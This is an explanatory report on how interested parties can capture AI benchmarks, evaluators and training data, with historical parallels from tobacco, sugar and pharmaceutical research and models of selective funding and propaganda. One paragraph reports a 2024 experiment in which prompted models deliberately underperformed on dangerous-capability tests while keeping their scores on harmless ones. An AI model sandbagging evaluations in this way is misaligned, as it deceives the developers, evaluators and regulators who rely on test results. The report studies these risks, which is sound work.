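# Commercial capture of AI evaluations and training data: how interested parties can steer them, how to detect it, and which conflict-of-interest rules help

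## What commercial capture means and who has an interest in AI measurement and training data

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how reliably it can do it, or what harm it could cause. Developers rely on evaluations to decide what to release, customers rely on them to choose products, and lawmakers have begun to write them into statutes. Many of the organisations that pay for these tests, run them or supply material for them also earn money from AI or from AI output about their products. They are interested parties, meaning people or organisations that gain or lose depending on an evaluation's results or a model's output.

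Commercial capture occurs when interested parties shape what evaluators measure or report, or what models learn, in ways that favour themselves. This can happen without intent and without anyone saying anything false. The concern comes from the tobacco and drug industries, where companies biased research on their own products, often with genuine studies. Researchers now ask whether the same thing happens to AI benchmarks, leaderboards, outside evaluators and the text models learn from.

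### How a model learns, and how it looks things up

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set these weights in stages, which are described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. They first collect the text from which the model will learn, called a training corpus, much of it from the open internet. They then remove duplicates and some harmful or private material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes to make later predictions slightly better. Pretraining involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each document makes small changes to the weights, but is not stored as a file in the finished model.

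Developers then fine-tune the model on more carefully chosen material: sample answers written by people, human ratings of the model's own answers, and problems with checkable solutions. They usually alternate between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet their specification, so the choice of test affects the finished model.

Retrieval, unlike training, leaves the model's weights unchanged. When someone asks a question, the system searches the web or a store of documents and copies what it finds into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes an answer from both. A product page that a company posts this morning can therefore appear in an answer this afternoon. The page can affect the weights only if the developer collects it, keeps it after filtering, and uses it in a later training run. If the company takes the page down, retrieval of it soon stops, but a model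 already trained on it doesn't change.

### How a test produces a result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies of benchmarking and describes the parts of a benchmark. Each item pairs an input with a reference answer, and a metric turns the model's successes and failures into a number. For example, a model that gets 410 of 500 questions right scores 82%. Because the run is automatic, the score looks more objective than it is. People chose the questions, reference answers, prompt wording and number of attempts beforehand, and small changes in prompts or formatting can move a score substantially. In one of the reviewed studies, only four of 24 prominent benchmarks came with scripts for reproducing the results.

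Test questions are also often on the web, so they can end up in the training data, and a model may then recall answers instead of working them out. This is called contamination. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems added later. To guard against contamination, some benchmark makers keep a held-out set of questions that they never show to developers.

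A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their scores or by users' votes. The best known, Arena (formerly LMArena), began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023 and uses votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to be ranked. A regression turns the wins and losses into one score per model and corrects for some models appearing more often than others. Arena also tests unreleased models under anonymous labels and gives those results to the developer privately.

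An outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, is an organisation that tests a model it did not build and does not own. It often produces a written judgement, for instance on whether a model would help a novice in biology make a dangerous pathogen. The evaluator works out what such help would look like, tries to bring out the ability with prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, and interprets the results. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that this can require much deeper access than the public has. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the labs with privileges close to an employee's.

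### What counts as capture

A company can bias a body of evidence even if every study in it is sound. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. In "industrial selection", a company chooses from scientists with varied views and methods, and funds those who already suit it. The funding doesn't change what these scientists say, but over time there are more of them, with bigger budgets and better jobs.

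Companies can also steer findings through study design, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits of its platform to well-being, they accepted results at p < 0.1. This is a lenient standard, because when no effect exists, chance alone produces a result that meets it about one time in ten. Joint projects on possible harm to the 2020 US election applied stricter corrections for testing many outcomes at once. One of them found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump after people withdrew from the platform. The raw p-value was 0.015 and the corrected value was 0.076, so the result counted as not significant, though it would have met the well-being standard. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and the contrast does not prove that anyone chose a threshold to get a particular result. But a company that could choose the threshold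 for each study could steer the conclusions without falsifying any data.

Fraud requires a deliberate falsehood, such as an invented score. It can be a means of capture, but a captured result may contain no false statements. Honest error can also make a test badly misleading, but it doesn't favour any particular party. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20% once researchers removed the images with drains.

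Ordinary competition to score well is harder to separate from capture. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. If the company is open about the cost, the score is a real result for an expensive way of running a model. Firms also train hard on whatever the popular benchmarks reward, and this alone can make scores diverge from what customers get. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. The benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than the customers did, and scores diverged from customer satisfaction even though no developer had any say over the tests. Because this mismatch was built into the simulation, the result illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the effect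 in the real market. A gap between scores and usefulness is therefore not by itself a sign of capture. Showing capture also requires linking the gap to an interested party's influence on the design of the test, the terms of access, the choice of results to publish, or the training text.

Commercial capture is related to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who should oversee it, because officials act on evidence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued the mechanisms by which AI companies capture regulation and found that influence over discourse and knowledge was one of the two most frequent categories.

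### Interested parties and their routes of influence

An interested party can pay for measurement, control access to models or supply text. Payment includes grants to benchmark makers and fees to evaluators. A developer controls access by deciding who may test a model, when, for how long and with what right to publish, which costs it almost nothing. Supplying text includes selling fine-tuning data and publishing placed text, which is text put online so that AI systems will learn from it or retrieve it.

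| Interested party | What it stands to gain | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Sales, investment, lighter regulation | Payment and control of access |
| Benchmark and leaderboard companies | Fees from the developers they test; standing as the test that everyone quotes | Running the measurement that others pay for |
| Sellers of training data | Orders for data, above all where a test exposes a weakness | Text for fine-tuning; some also run tests |
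| Brands | Favourable mentions when people ask an AI system what to buy | Placed text |
| Advocacy groups | Answers that repeat their framing; results that support the policies they want | Placed text, or tests of their own |
| Donors who hold shares in developers | A rise in the value of the shares | Grants to evaluators and benchmark makers |

Developers are in the strongest position to steer AI evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely dictate what to assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what to release and how to interpret the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they select, whereas nobody would leave crash tests to the carmaker. "Entirely" is a slight overstatement, since government bodies such as the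 UK AI Security Institute also test models, though they too depend on developers for early access.

A developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because it may keep regulators away. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models maintained their performance on tests of harmless ones. Anyone looking for bias first has to work out whether the interested party would want a high or a low score.

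Arena's conflict of interest grew quickly after September 2025, when it began selling detailed evaluations to companies, including the labs whose models it ranks. Eight months later its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they release models. When the company announced the service in LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, it promised to rank all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Neither the pledge nor the revenue shows whether the ranking is fair.

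The firms that sell human-made training data are bigger businesses. The Next Web puts Mercor's annualised revenue above $1 billion and Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training alone at nearly $1 billion by April 2026. Scale AI, which competes with them, also publishes the SEAL leaderboards, so it both helps developers improve their models and grades models.

Donors and advocacy groups may have an interest that has little to do with money. Eriksson and colleagues cite research on how movements such as effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, inform AI safety research and benchmark competitions. A donor who owns shares in a developer might sincerely want a harsh test of its model, even though the model's success would make the donor richer. The shares are still a conflict of interest, because a conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a judgement,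 whether or not it does.

### Why the results matter

Few buyers can check for themselves how well a model reasons or codes, so, as Dave and colleagues note, they rely on scores instead. Investors fund models with high scores, which gives every developer more reason to chase them. Journalists use the same scores to report on AI progress, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that developers highlight when they release models and concludes that these serve market positioning more than scientific measurement.

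Evaluations now carry legal weight as well. On 7 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From 2028, developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party for a yearly audit of their compliance. A developer that breaks the law can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report. But the developer still hires the auditor, and Thurnherr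 and colleagues warn that an evaluator who depends on continued demand from the companies it evaluates has a reason to keep them happy.

Companies can also gain from how officials think about tests in general. In an essay in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies describe benchmarks and evaluations in the language of technical standards, and that this helps make corporate expertise look like a legitimate basis for policy.

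### The case for industry money, and how to read a conflict

Thurnherr and colleagues stress that much of the expertise and data that evaluations need sits in private companies. Public agencies also tend to be cautious about spending taxpayers' money in an untried field. Arguably, it is also fair for the companies to pay most of the cost of testing advanced models, since they stand to gain the most from them. Without their money, some tests might not exist. Arena's public ranking is free to read, and the company behind it is funded partly by fees from labs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Even *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which is motivated by concern about scientific independence, acknowledges that industry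 investment may bring society substantial benefits.

This is a good argument for letting industry pay, but a weaker one for letting the funder also choose the questions, the evaluator and the results that the public sees. The need for inside expertise is still a reason to involve companies in some of those choices.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a result for bias, and the check needs evidence beyond the conflict itself. *IBIB* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of AI systems for businesses. All its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and they rank eleven systems from other firms, including several competitors. Iterate.ai funded the study and paid the $245.99 cost of running the models. The authors disclose all of this and leave their own company's results out of the paper. They also acknowledge that readers cannot verify a benchmark whose documents are private.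 Whether the ranking is biased remains unknown. To find out, someone without a stake would have to run the same eleven systems on comparable documents and see whether Iterate.ai's competitors do better than they did in *IBIB*.

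## How funders steered the evidence on tobacco, sugar and drugs

Readers of a sponsored study can often see who paid for it, but rarely what else the sponsor did. Tobacco is an exception because lawsuits in the 1990s forced cigarette makers to release millions of internal documents, which let researchers compare what the companies knew with what they paid for and what they published. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses these documents to list the companies' tactics. The companies funded and published favourable research, hid their part in it, suppressed or attacked unfavourable research, tried to change scientific standards, and took their own interpretation of the evidence to the press and policymakers. Archives and court cases have since revealed some of the same tactics in the sugar and drug industries.

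### Choosing the questions

In 1953 researchers in New York showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers. That December the heads of six US tobacco companies agreed to "fight science with science", as *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) puts it. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a prominent geneticist to run it. They told the public that the committee would fund independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. Internal documents from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, show that the committee's real purpose was public relations.

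The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, spent most of its money on other subjects. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how the lawyers who controlled much of the funding rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and looked for projects that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. By 1986 the council had awarded more than $130 million in grants and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this work was sound, and some of it was important. For example, the committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was useful to the industry, which wanted people to think about causes other than cigarettes.

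A later body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, had two routes to funding. Between 1989 and 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects that a scientific board had reviewed and $4.0 million to projects that tobacco executives had picked. Of the reviewed projects, 70% studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of the projects picked by executives dealt with second-hand smoke, and industry witnesses used some of them at government hearings. The share of the money that went through scientific review, 74%, looks reassuring, and the bias shows up only when one compares the topics funded through each route.

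The 1998 legal settlement between the companies and 46 US states dissolved both bodies. Two years later Philip Morris started a new research programme with a similar structure, and three of its six advisory board members had been affiliated with the Center for Indoor Air Research. A 2006 court ruling banned US tobacco companies from re-creating the old organisations in form or function, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science*, research that Philip Morris International has funded through a foundation since 2017 has again drawn attention away from the industry's harms. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* that industry-funded research clusters in chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and agriculture, and much less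 often concerns health.

### Paying for the summary

Few officials or doctors read the original studies. They read reviews, so a company that influences the reviews can sway them without changing the studies. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of these (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) came to that conclusion.

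Barnes and Bero then checked whether something else could explain the split, using a regression that also accounted for each review's methodological quality, peer review, topic and year. Industry affiliation was the only factor clearly associated with the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88. Before adjustment the ratio was about 94, because the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for others. Affiliated authors were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm (94% against 13%). People often misread the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, and Bero herself glosses it as "about 90 times more likely". Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 16 to 477, because only two affiliated reviews went against the industry, but even the low end is a very large effect.

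A review's methodological quality did not predict its conclusion, though the estimate for quality is so imprecise that the study could have missed a real effect. Still, a checker who graded only the methods would probably have missed the split. The study also doesn't show what caused the association. The industry may have changed some authors' minds or hired people who already agreed with it.

The tobacco industry also used conferences to produce summaries. Researchers found 11 published symposia on passive smoking from 1965 to 1993. The industry had sponsored at least six, and none had been peer reviewed. Of the symposium articles, 46% agreed with the industry that tobacco smoke was not harmful, compared with 20% of a random sample of journal articles. Only 22% of the symposium articles disclosed their funding, compared with 60% of the journal articles. The industry later cited symposium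 articles to regulators as if they were peer-reviewed papers.

The best-known case outside tobacco concerns sugar. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns and colleagues, 2016) uses the sugar trade's internal documents to reconstruct a payment to Harvard nutrition scientists. In 1964 John Hickson, an executive of the Sugar Research Foundation, proposed paying for research to "refute our detractors". In July 1965, just after a medical journal had published articles linking sugar to heart disease, he approached Mark Hegsted of Harvard. Hegsted and a colleague received $6,500, or about $48,000 in 2016 money, according to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*. The money was for a review of papers that found "some special metabolic peril" in sugar, and Hegsted asked Hickson to supply the papers. The sugar industry also had a direct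 link to tobacco. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reports that the tobacco committee hired the sugar industry's first scientific director in 1954.

The review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease. *In defense of sugar*, a later study of the industry's publicity, describes how the review stressed the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar while overstating the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat. Readers can look for this uneven standard of proof without knowing who paid for a review, by checking whether each criticism it makes of the studies it discounts applies equally to the studies it favors.

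Researchers disagree about how much the payment mattered. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argued in *Science* in 2018 that there was "no 'smoking gun'", as CUNY School of Public Health's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) reports. They wrote that by the 1960s an influential group of scientists already considered dietary fat a likely risk factor, based on extensive research. The free-market Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the ‘Big Sugar’ Conspiracy Theory* adds that Hegsted had published his own work on fat and cholesterol in 1965, two years before the review appeared. Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that the critics had relied on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary.

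The documents show that the foundation paid for the review and why, but not that the review changed the course of nutrition science. Johns and Oppenheimer make a good argument that the field was already moving toward blaming fat. But Hegsted's earlier work on fat doesn't clear the foundation, because a sponsor who wants a review that blames fat has good reason to hire someone who already believes it.

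### Setting the terms of a comparison

A drug company that runs a trial chooses what to compare its drug with. It can pick an old and weak rival, or give a good rival at too low a dose to work well, or at so high a dose that patients suffer side effects. The trial can be honest in every other respect. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that in 90% of the company-sponsored ones the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Olanzapine tended to beat risperidone when the maker of olanzapine paid, and to lose when the maker of risperidone paid. Both can't be better than each other. Among the possible explanations that Heres and colleagues identified were the choice of doses, how fast doctors raised them, and which patients could enter the trial. (Pooled estimates across many drugs are a separate matter, because they depend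 on which studies one counts as comparable.)

Tobacco companies tried to shape the standards that officials and engineers used. In the 1990s Philip Morris promoted "good epidemiological practice", a set of rules it wanted European officials to apply before acting on a study. One rule would have had them disregard any relative risk below 2, meaning that an exposure less than doubled a person's risk. A large European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%, a relative risk of 1.16. Under the rule, officials would have had to ignore that finding, however careful the study was and however many people breathed the smoke. The campaign had not produced a European resolution by late 2000. The industry had more success with US ventilation engineers. After it supplied them with data, they adopted an indoor air standard that dealt with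 comfort and ignored the health effects of second-hand smoke.

### Holding back results and hiding authors

Companies can also run fair trials and publish only some of them. This is usually hard to detect because outsiders don't know what is missing. But the US Food and Drug Administration had a file on each antidepressant trial that companies had registered with it to support an application to sell a drug. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in journals.

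The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and only three were published as negative. A doctor who read the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive, although the regulator had judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The published effect of the drugs was on average about a third larger than the effect in the regulator's files. The files still showed a benefit, so selective publication had exaggerated a real effect. Registering a study in advance, which fixes its questions and measures before anyone knows the results, is meant to expose such gaps.

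Tobacco companies had more control because they ran much of the research themselves. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany. Studies there found that smoke from the burning tip of a cigarette was more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales. The company did not publish these findings, which were evidence against the claim that second-hand smoke was harmless.

The tobacco industry funded another project to counter an influential 1981 Japanese study, which had found more lung cancer among people exposed to second-hand smoke. The industry argued that some supposed non-smokers in such studies had really smoked, and it paid for a new study in Japan to support this argument. A law firm managed the project, a tobacco company scientist supervised the research, and an industry consultant published the results in 1995 as sole author. The article acknowledged money "from several companies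 of the tobacco industry", but readers could not tell from this who had designed and run the study. Years later, one of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, reported that the published analysis had left out data that didn't fit the industry's argument, and that the conclusion changed when the full data were used.

Ghostwriting hides the company's role altogether. In the 1980s the International Advertising Association published two versions of a report on tobacco advertising bans in 16 countries, with a marketing professor as editor. The report concluded that the bans had not been accompanied by a significant fall in smoking, and the professor presented the findings to the US Congress. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, used internal documents and court testimony to trace the writing to British American Tobacco.

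Court documents about rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, show a similar practice in medicine. Its maker, Merck, withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Joseph Ross and colleagues reported in 2008 that Merck employees had drafted articles on the company's trials and that academics had then joined as authors, often listed first. Of the 24 trial articles, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only half of the 72 review articles disclosed either the company's sponsorship or payments to the author. A ghostwritten article can still be accurate, but readers can't take the company's interest into account if the byline hides it.

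A congressional inquiry found altered and fabricated data in one study from the Center for Indoor Air Research. The study had concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean despite moderate smoking.

### How money can bias a field in which nobody lies

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that companies can bias a field through industrial selection, which means funding scientists who already suit them, even if the money changes no scientist's views. Disputes about industry funding often focus on integrity instead, with critics suspecting that money has corrupted the researchers and the researchers denying it, often sincerely.

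Their historical case concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias. Most heart attacks began with an arrhythmia, so many cardiologists expected that suppressing arrhythmias would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had put forward the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs might sometimes make arrhythmias worse, and his group tested them by counting deaths. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats. This took days or weeks, whereas a study of survival took years and cost far more.

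Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. These researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels, and by the early 1980s even people without industry funding had adopted their method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a randomised trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps more. Morganroth held the same views on method before and after the companies hired him, and many industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger.

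The money might still have influenced these people without their noticing. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which funding cannot change anyone's mind.

1. Twenty researchers compare two options. Leaving patients alone succeeds 50% of the time and the drug succeeds 45% of the time, but the researchers don't know this.
2. Their methods differ. The rate of success that each one records for an option comes from a bell curve around the true rate. A researcher who counts steadier heartbeats might see the drug succeed 52% of the time, and one who counts survivors might see 43%.
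3. In each round every researcher tries the option that he or she thinks better, on somewhere between 50 and 100 patients. Researchers share results with their contacts and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy a productive one.
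5. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. The funding pays for 20 or 100 extra patients per round.

Funded researchers influence their colleagues more because they produce more data, and they also train more successors. Suppose one of 20 researchers leaves and a newcomer joins, while the other 19 each treat 75 patients a round. Each of the 19 then has about a 5% chance of passing on their method to the newcomer. If the company pays for one of them to treat 100 more patients, that researcher's chance rises to about 11%. Over many replacements, the favoured method spreads through the field, even though nobody has switched to it for money.

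In the simulations, even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger funding made it less likely still. Funding had this effect only when researchers used different methods, because otherwise the company could gain nothing by choosing whom to fund. Variety of method also did some harm without any company, because a community could drift towards a misleading method by chance.

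Holman and Bruner then added a public funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, which gave grants to anyone who treated more than 75 patients a round. This made matters worse. About half the researchers would qualify on their own, but about 90% would qualify with 20 extra patients from the company, because they would then need only more than 55 of their own. The public funder was therefore rewarding people for having received company money. The community did much better when the funder ignored company-funded patients in judging productivity. An independent funder can thus amplify the bias if it judges applicants by a record that the company helped to build.

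The model makes the company's job easier than it really is. The simulated company knows exactly how much each researcher's method biases results in the drug's favor, while a real one has to guess from past results. The simulated researchers can never discover that a method is flawed, whereas cardiologists eventually did by running a trial that counted deaths. The simulation shows that selection alone can bias a field, but historical and statistical evidence is needed to determine how often this happens and how large the bias is.

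### How true results can mislead

A company may not need to fund research to steer how people see the evidence. In 1954 the tobacco committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and cast doubt on the rest. Weatherall and colleagues built a model to test how well this tactic can work when every study is genuine.

Scientists again choose between two options. They know that option A succeeds 50% of the time, but not whether option B is slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact slightly better. Scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times per round, share the results with their contacts and update their beliefs. Policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical of B, listen to some of the scientists, and update in the same way. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and, each round, forwards to the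 policymakers only those in which B succeeded less than half the time.

Under many settings, the scientists became more than 99% confident of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. The propagandist misled the policymakers without inventing any evidence or influencing any scientists.

The size of the studies matters a great deal. Suppose that B's true success rate is 55%. By chance alone, B will succeed in fewer than half the trials in about 26% of 10-trial studies, but in only about 13% of 100-trial studies. Now suppose that a field can run 1,000 trials in total and has to decide how to divide them among studies.

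| Division of 1,000 trials | Chance that a given study falls below half | Expected number of such studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 trial | 45% | 450 |
| 100 studies of 10 trials | 26% | 26 |
| 10 studies of 100 trials | 13% | 1 or 2 |
| 1 study of 1,000 trials | under 0.1% | almost none |

Someone who wants to discredit B can therefore cite about 26 studies if the field runs small ones, but only one or two if it runs larger ones. The unfavourable small studies have 10 trials each and average 3.5 successes. A reader who saw only these studies would have about 260 trials with a 35% success rate, and might reasonably feel very sure that B was inferior.

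Bayes' rule gives the number of honest studies needed to cancel this. If B must succeed either 55% or 45% of the time, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 55/45, and each failure divides them by the same amount. A study's weight is then its successes minus its failures. An average 10-trial study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so its weight is +1. An average unfavourable one has 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures, so its weight is −3 and it cancels three average studies.

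With 20 scientists running 10-trial studies of B, the propagandist can forward about five unfavourable ones per round, with a total weight of about −16. A policymaker would have to hear directly from 16 of the 20 scientists just to stay in the same place. If the scientists run 100-trial studies, an average study has a weight of +10 and the propagandist's whole package is still only about −16, so hearing from two scientists is enough. (This arithmetic follows the main version of the model, in which policymakers may count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Without double counting the propagandist was weaker, but the pattern was similar.)

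Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help. If policymakers still listen to the same number, the extra scientists mainly produce more results that are misleading by chance, which the propagandist can pass on. Long scientific debates can also make things worse for the public, because the propagandist has more time to collect these results.

Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and publish only those that suited it, much as the antidepressant makers buried their failures. Here too, the best strategy was to divide the money into the smallest possible studies. A propagandist with the resources for 50 trials could mislead policymakers with many tiny studies, but not with a few good ones. Forwarding other people's results was often a better strategy, though. It is cheap, it doesn't depend on getting lucky results in one's own studies, and nobody can dismiss the studies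 as industry-funded. A company can also first fund scientists whose methods suit it, as in Holman and Bruner's model, and then publicise what they find.

Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. In another variant, a reporter tried to be balanced by giving policymakers one randomly chosen result supporting each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the reporter had picked two results at random.

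The policymakers in the model are rather naive, since they never ask why the propagandist's package contains only bad news about B. Real officials can be more suspicious, although this is hard when the messenger is a respected scientist. The model also can't prove what happened with tobacco. Smoking was deeply rooted in American culture, and the companies gave generously to politicians, so regulation might have been slow anyway. But the model does show why a checker would ask for the complete list of studies with the size of each. A dozen genuine results are weak evidence when the total number of studies is unknown, especially if the studies are small.

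### How far tobacco is a guide to AI

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the tobacco industry's funding of universities with that of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They identify four purposes of the tobacco funding: looking socially responsible, influencing universities, shaping what individual scientists study, and finding sympathetic academics. They then look for parallels, such as leaked documents showing that Google had told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" in some papers. They don't claim that technology companies set out to distort research, because no lawsuit has made public the internal files that would show it.

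Their main figures cover computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from one of the companies. Another 118 didn't publish enough information, so the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. Among professors who had written on the ethics of AI, the share was 58% (19 of 33), or 97% if past jobs and support during graduate study are included.

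These numbers show that conflicts of interest are common. We can't tell much from them about bias, because Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors as Barnes and Bero had done for reviews of passive smoking. The numbers also aren't evidence that the companies single out ethics researchers. Among professors working on any kind of AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding (also 58%) had received company money. A company that wanted to hire good engineers and support useful research might produce the same pattern.

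The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge. Cigarettes kill a large share of the people who use them as intended, and tobacco companies knew of the danger while denying it. AI products have many uses and benefits. Their possible harms range from bad advice to large-scale disasters, and are often harder to trace to a product than a cancer is to smoking. AI companies' interest in good scores also differs from the tobacco companies' interest in hiding one known danger.

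AI results are also often much faster and cheaper to check. Following smokers until they fell ill took decades, and a drug trial can take years, but anyone with access to a model can put thousands of questions to it in an afternoon. *IBIB*'s comparison of eleven business systems cost less than $250 to run. Larger tests are cheap too, so there is less excuse for the small, noisy studies that a selective funder needs. A misleading score on a public benchmark should therefore not last as long as the tobacco industry's claims did.

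This advantage has limits, because a retest requires the same model and the same questions, and a developer may withdraw the model or keep the questions private. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. Tests with human participants, such as those of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, remain slow and expensive. Repeating a badly chosen benchmark also produces the same misleading result, as repeated studies of heartbeats did.

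Each AI counterpart in the table below is a hypothesis to test. The historical cases show that companies have tried these tactics in other fields, and some show that the tactics worked.

| Tactic | Documented case | Possible AI counterpart (hypothesis to test) |
|---|---|---|
| Fund questions that lead away from the product | Tobacco money for other causes of cancer and for indoor air | Grants for AI safety topics that leave the funder's own models unexamined |
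| Fund people whose methods already suit the funder | Drugs for irregular heartbeats | Support for benchmark makers or evaluators whose usual methods flatter the funder's models |
| Measure a convenient substitute | Steadier heartbeats instead of survival | Exam-style scores instead of results in real work |
| Weaken the rival | Doses and patient selection in antipsychotic trials | Competing models run with poorer prompts, fewer tools or less computing |
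| Publish the successes | Antidepressant trials | Many private test runs or model versions, with only the best one reported |
| Pay for the summary | Reviews of passive smoking; the 1967 sugar review | Sponsored surveys and product comparisons that people or AI systems then cite |
| Conceal who wrote it | Advertising-ban reports; rofecoxib articles | Developers drafting an outside evaluator's report, or publishing text under someone else's name |
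| Raise the standard of proof | The proposal to ignore relative risks below 2 | Demands for proof of harm that no feasible test could supply |
| Pass on only the favourable results of others | The tobacco pamphlet of 1954 | Launch announcements that quote only the flattering independent tests |

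## Testing whether funding shifts the results of a body of research

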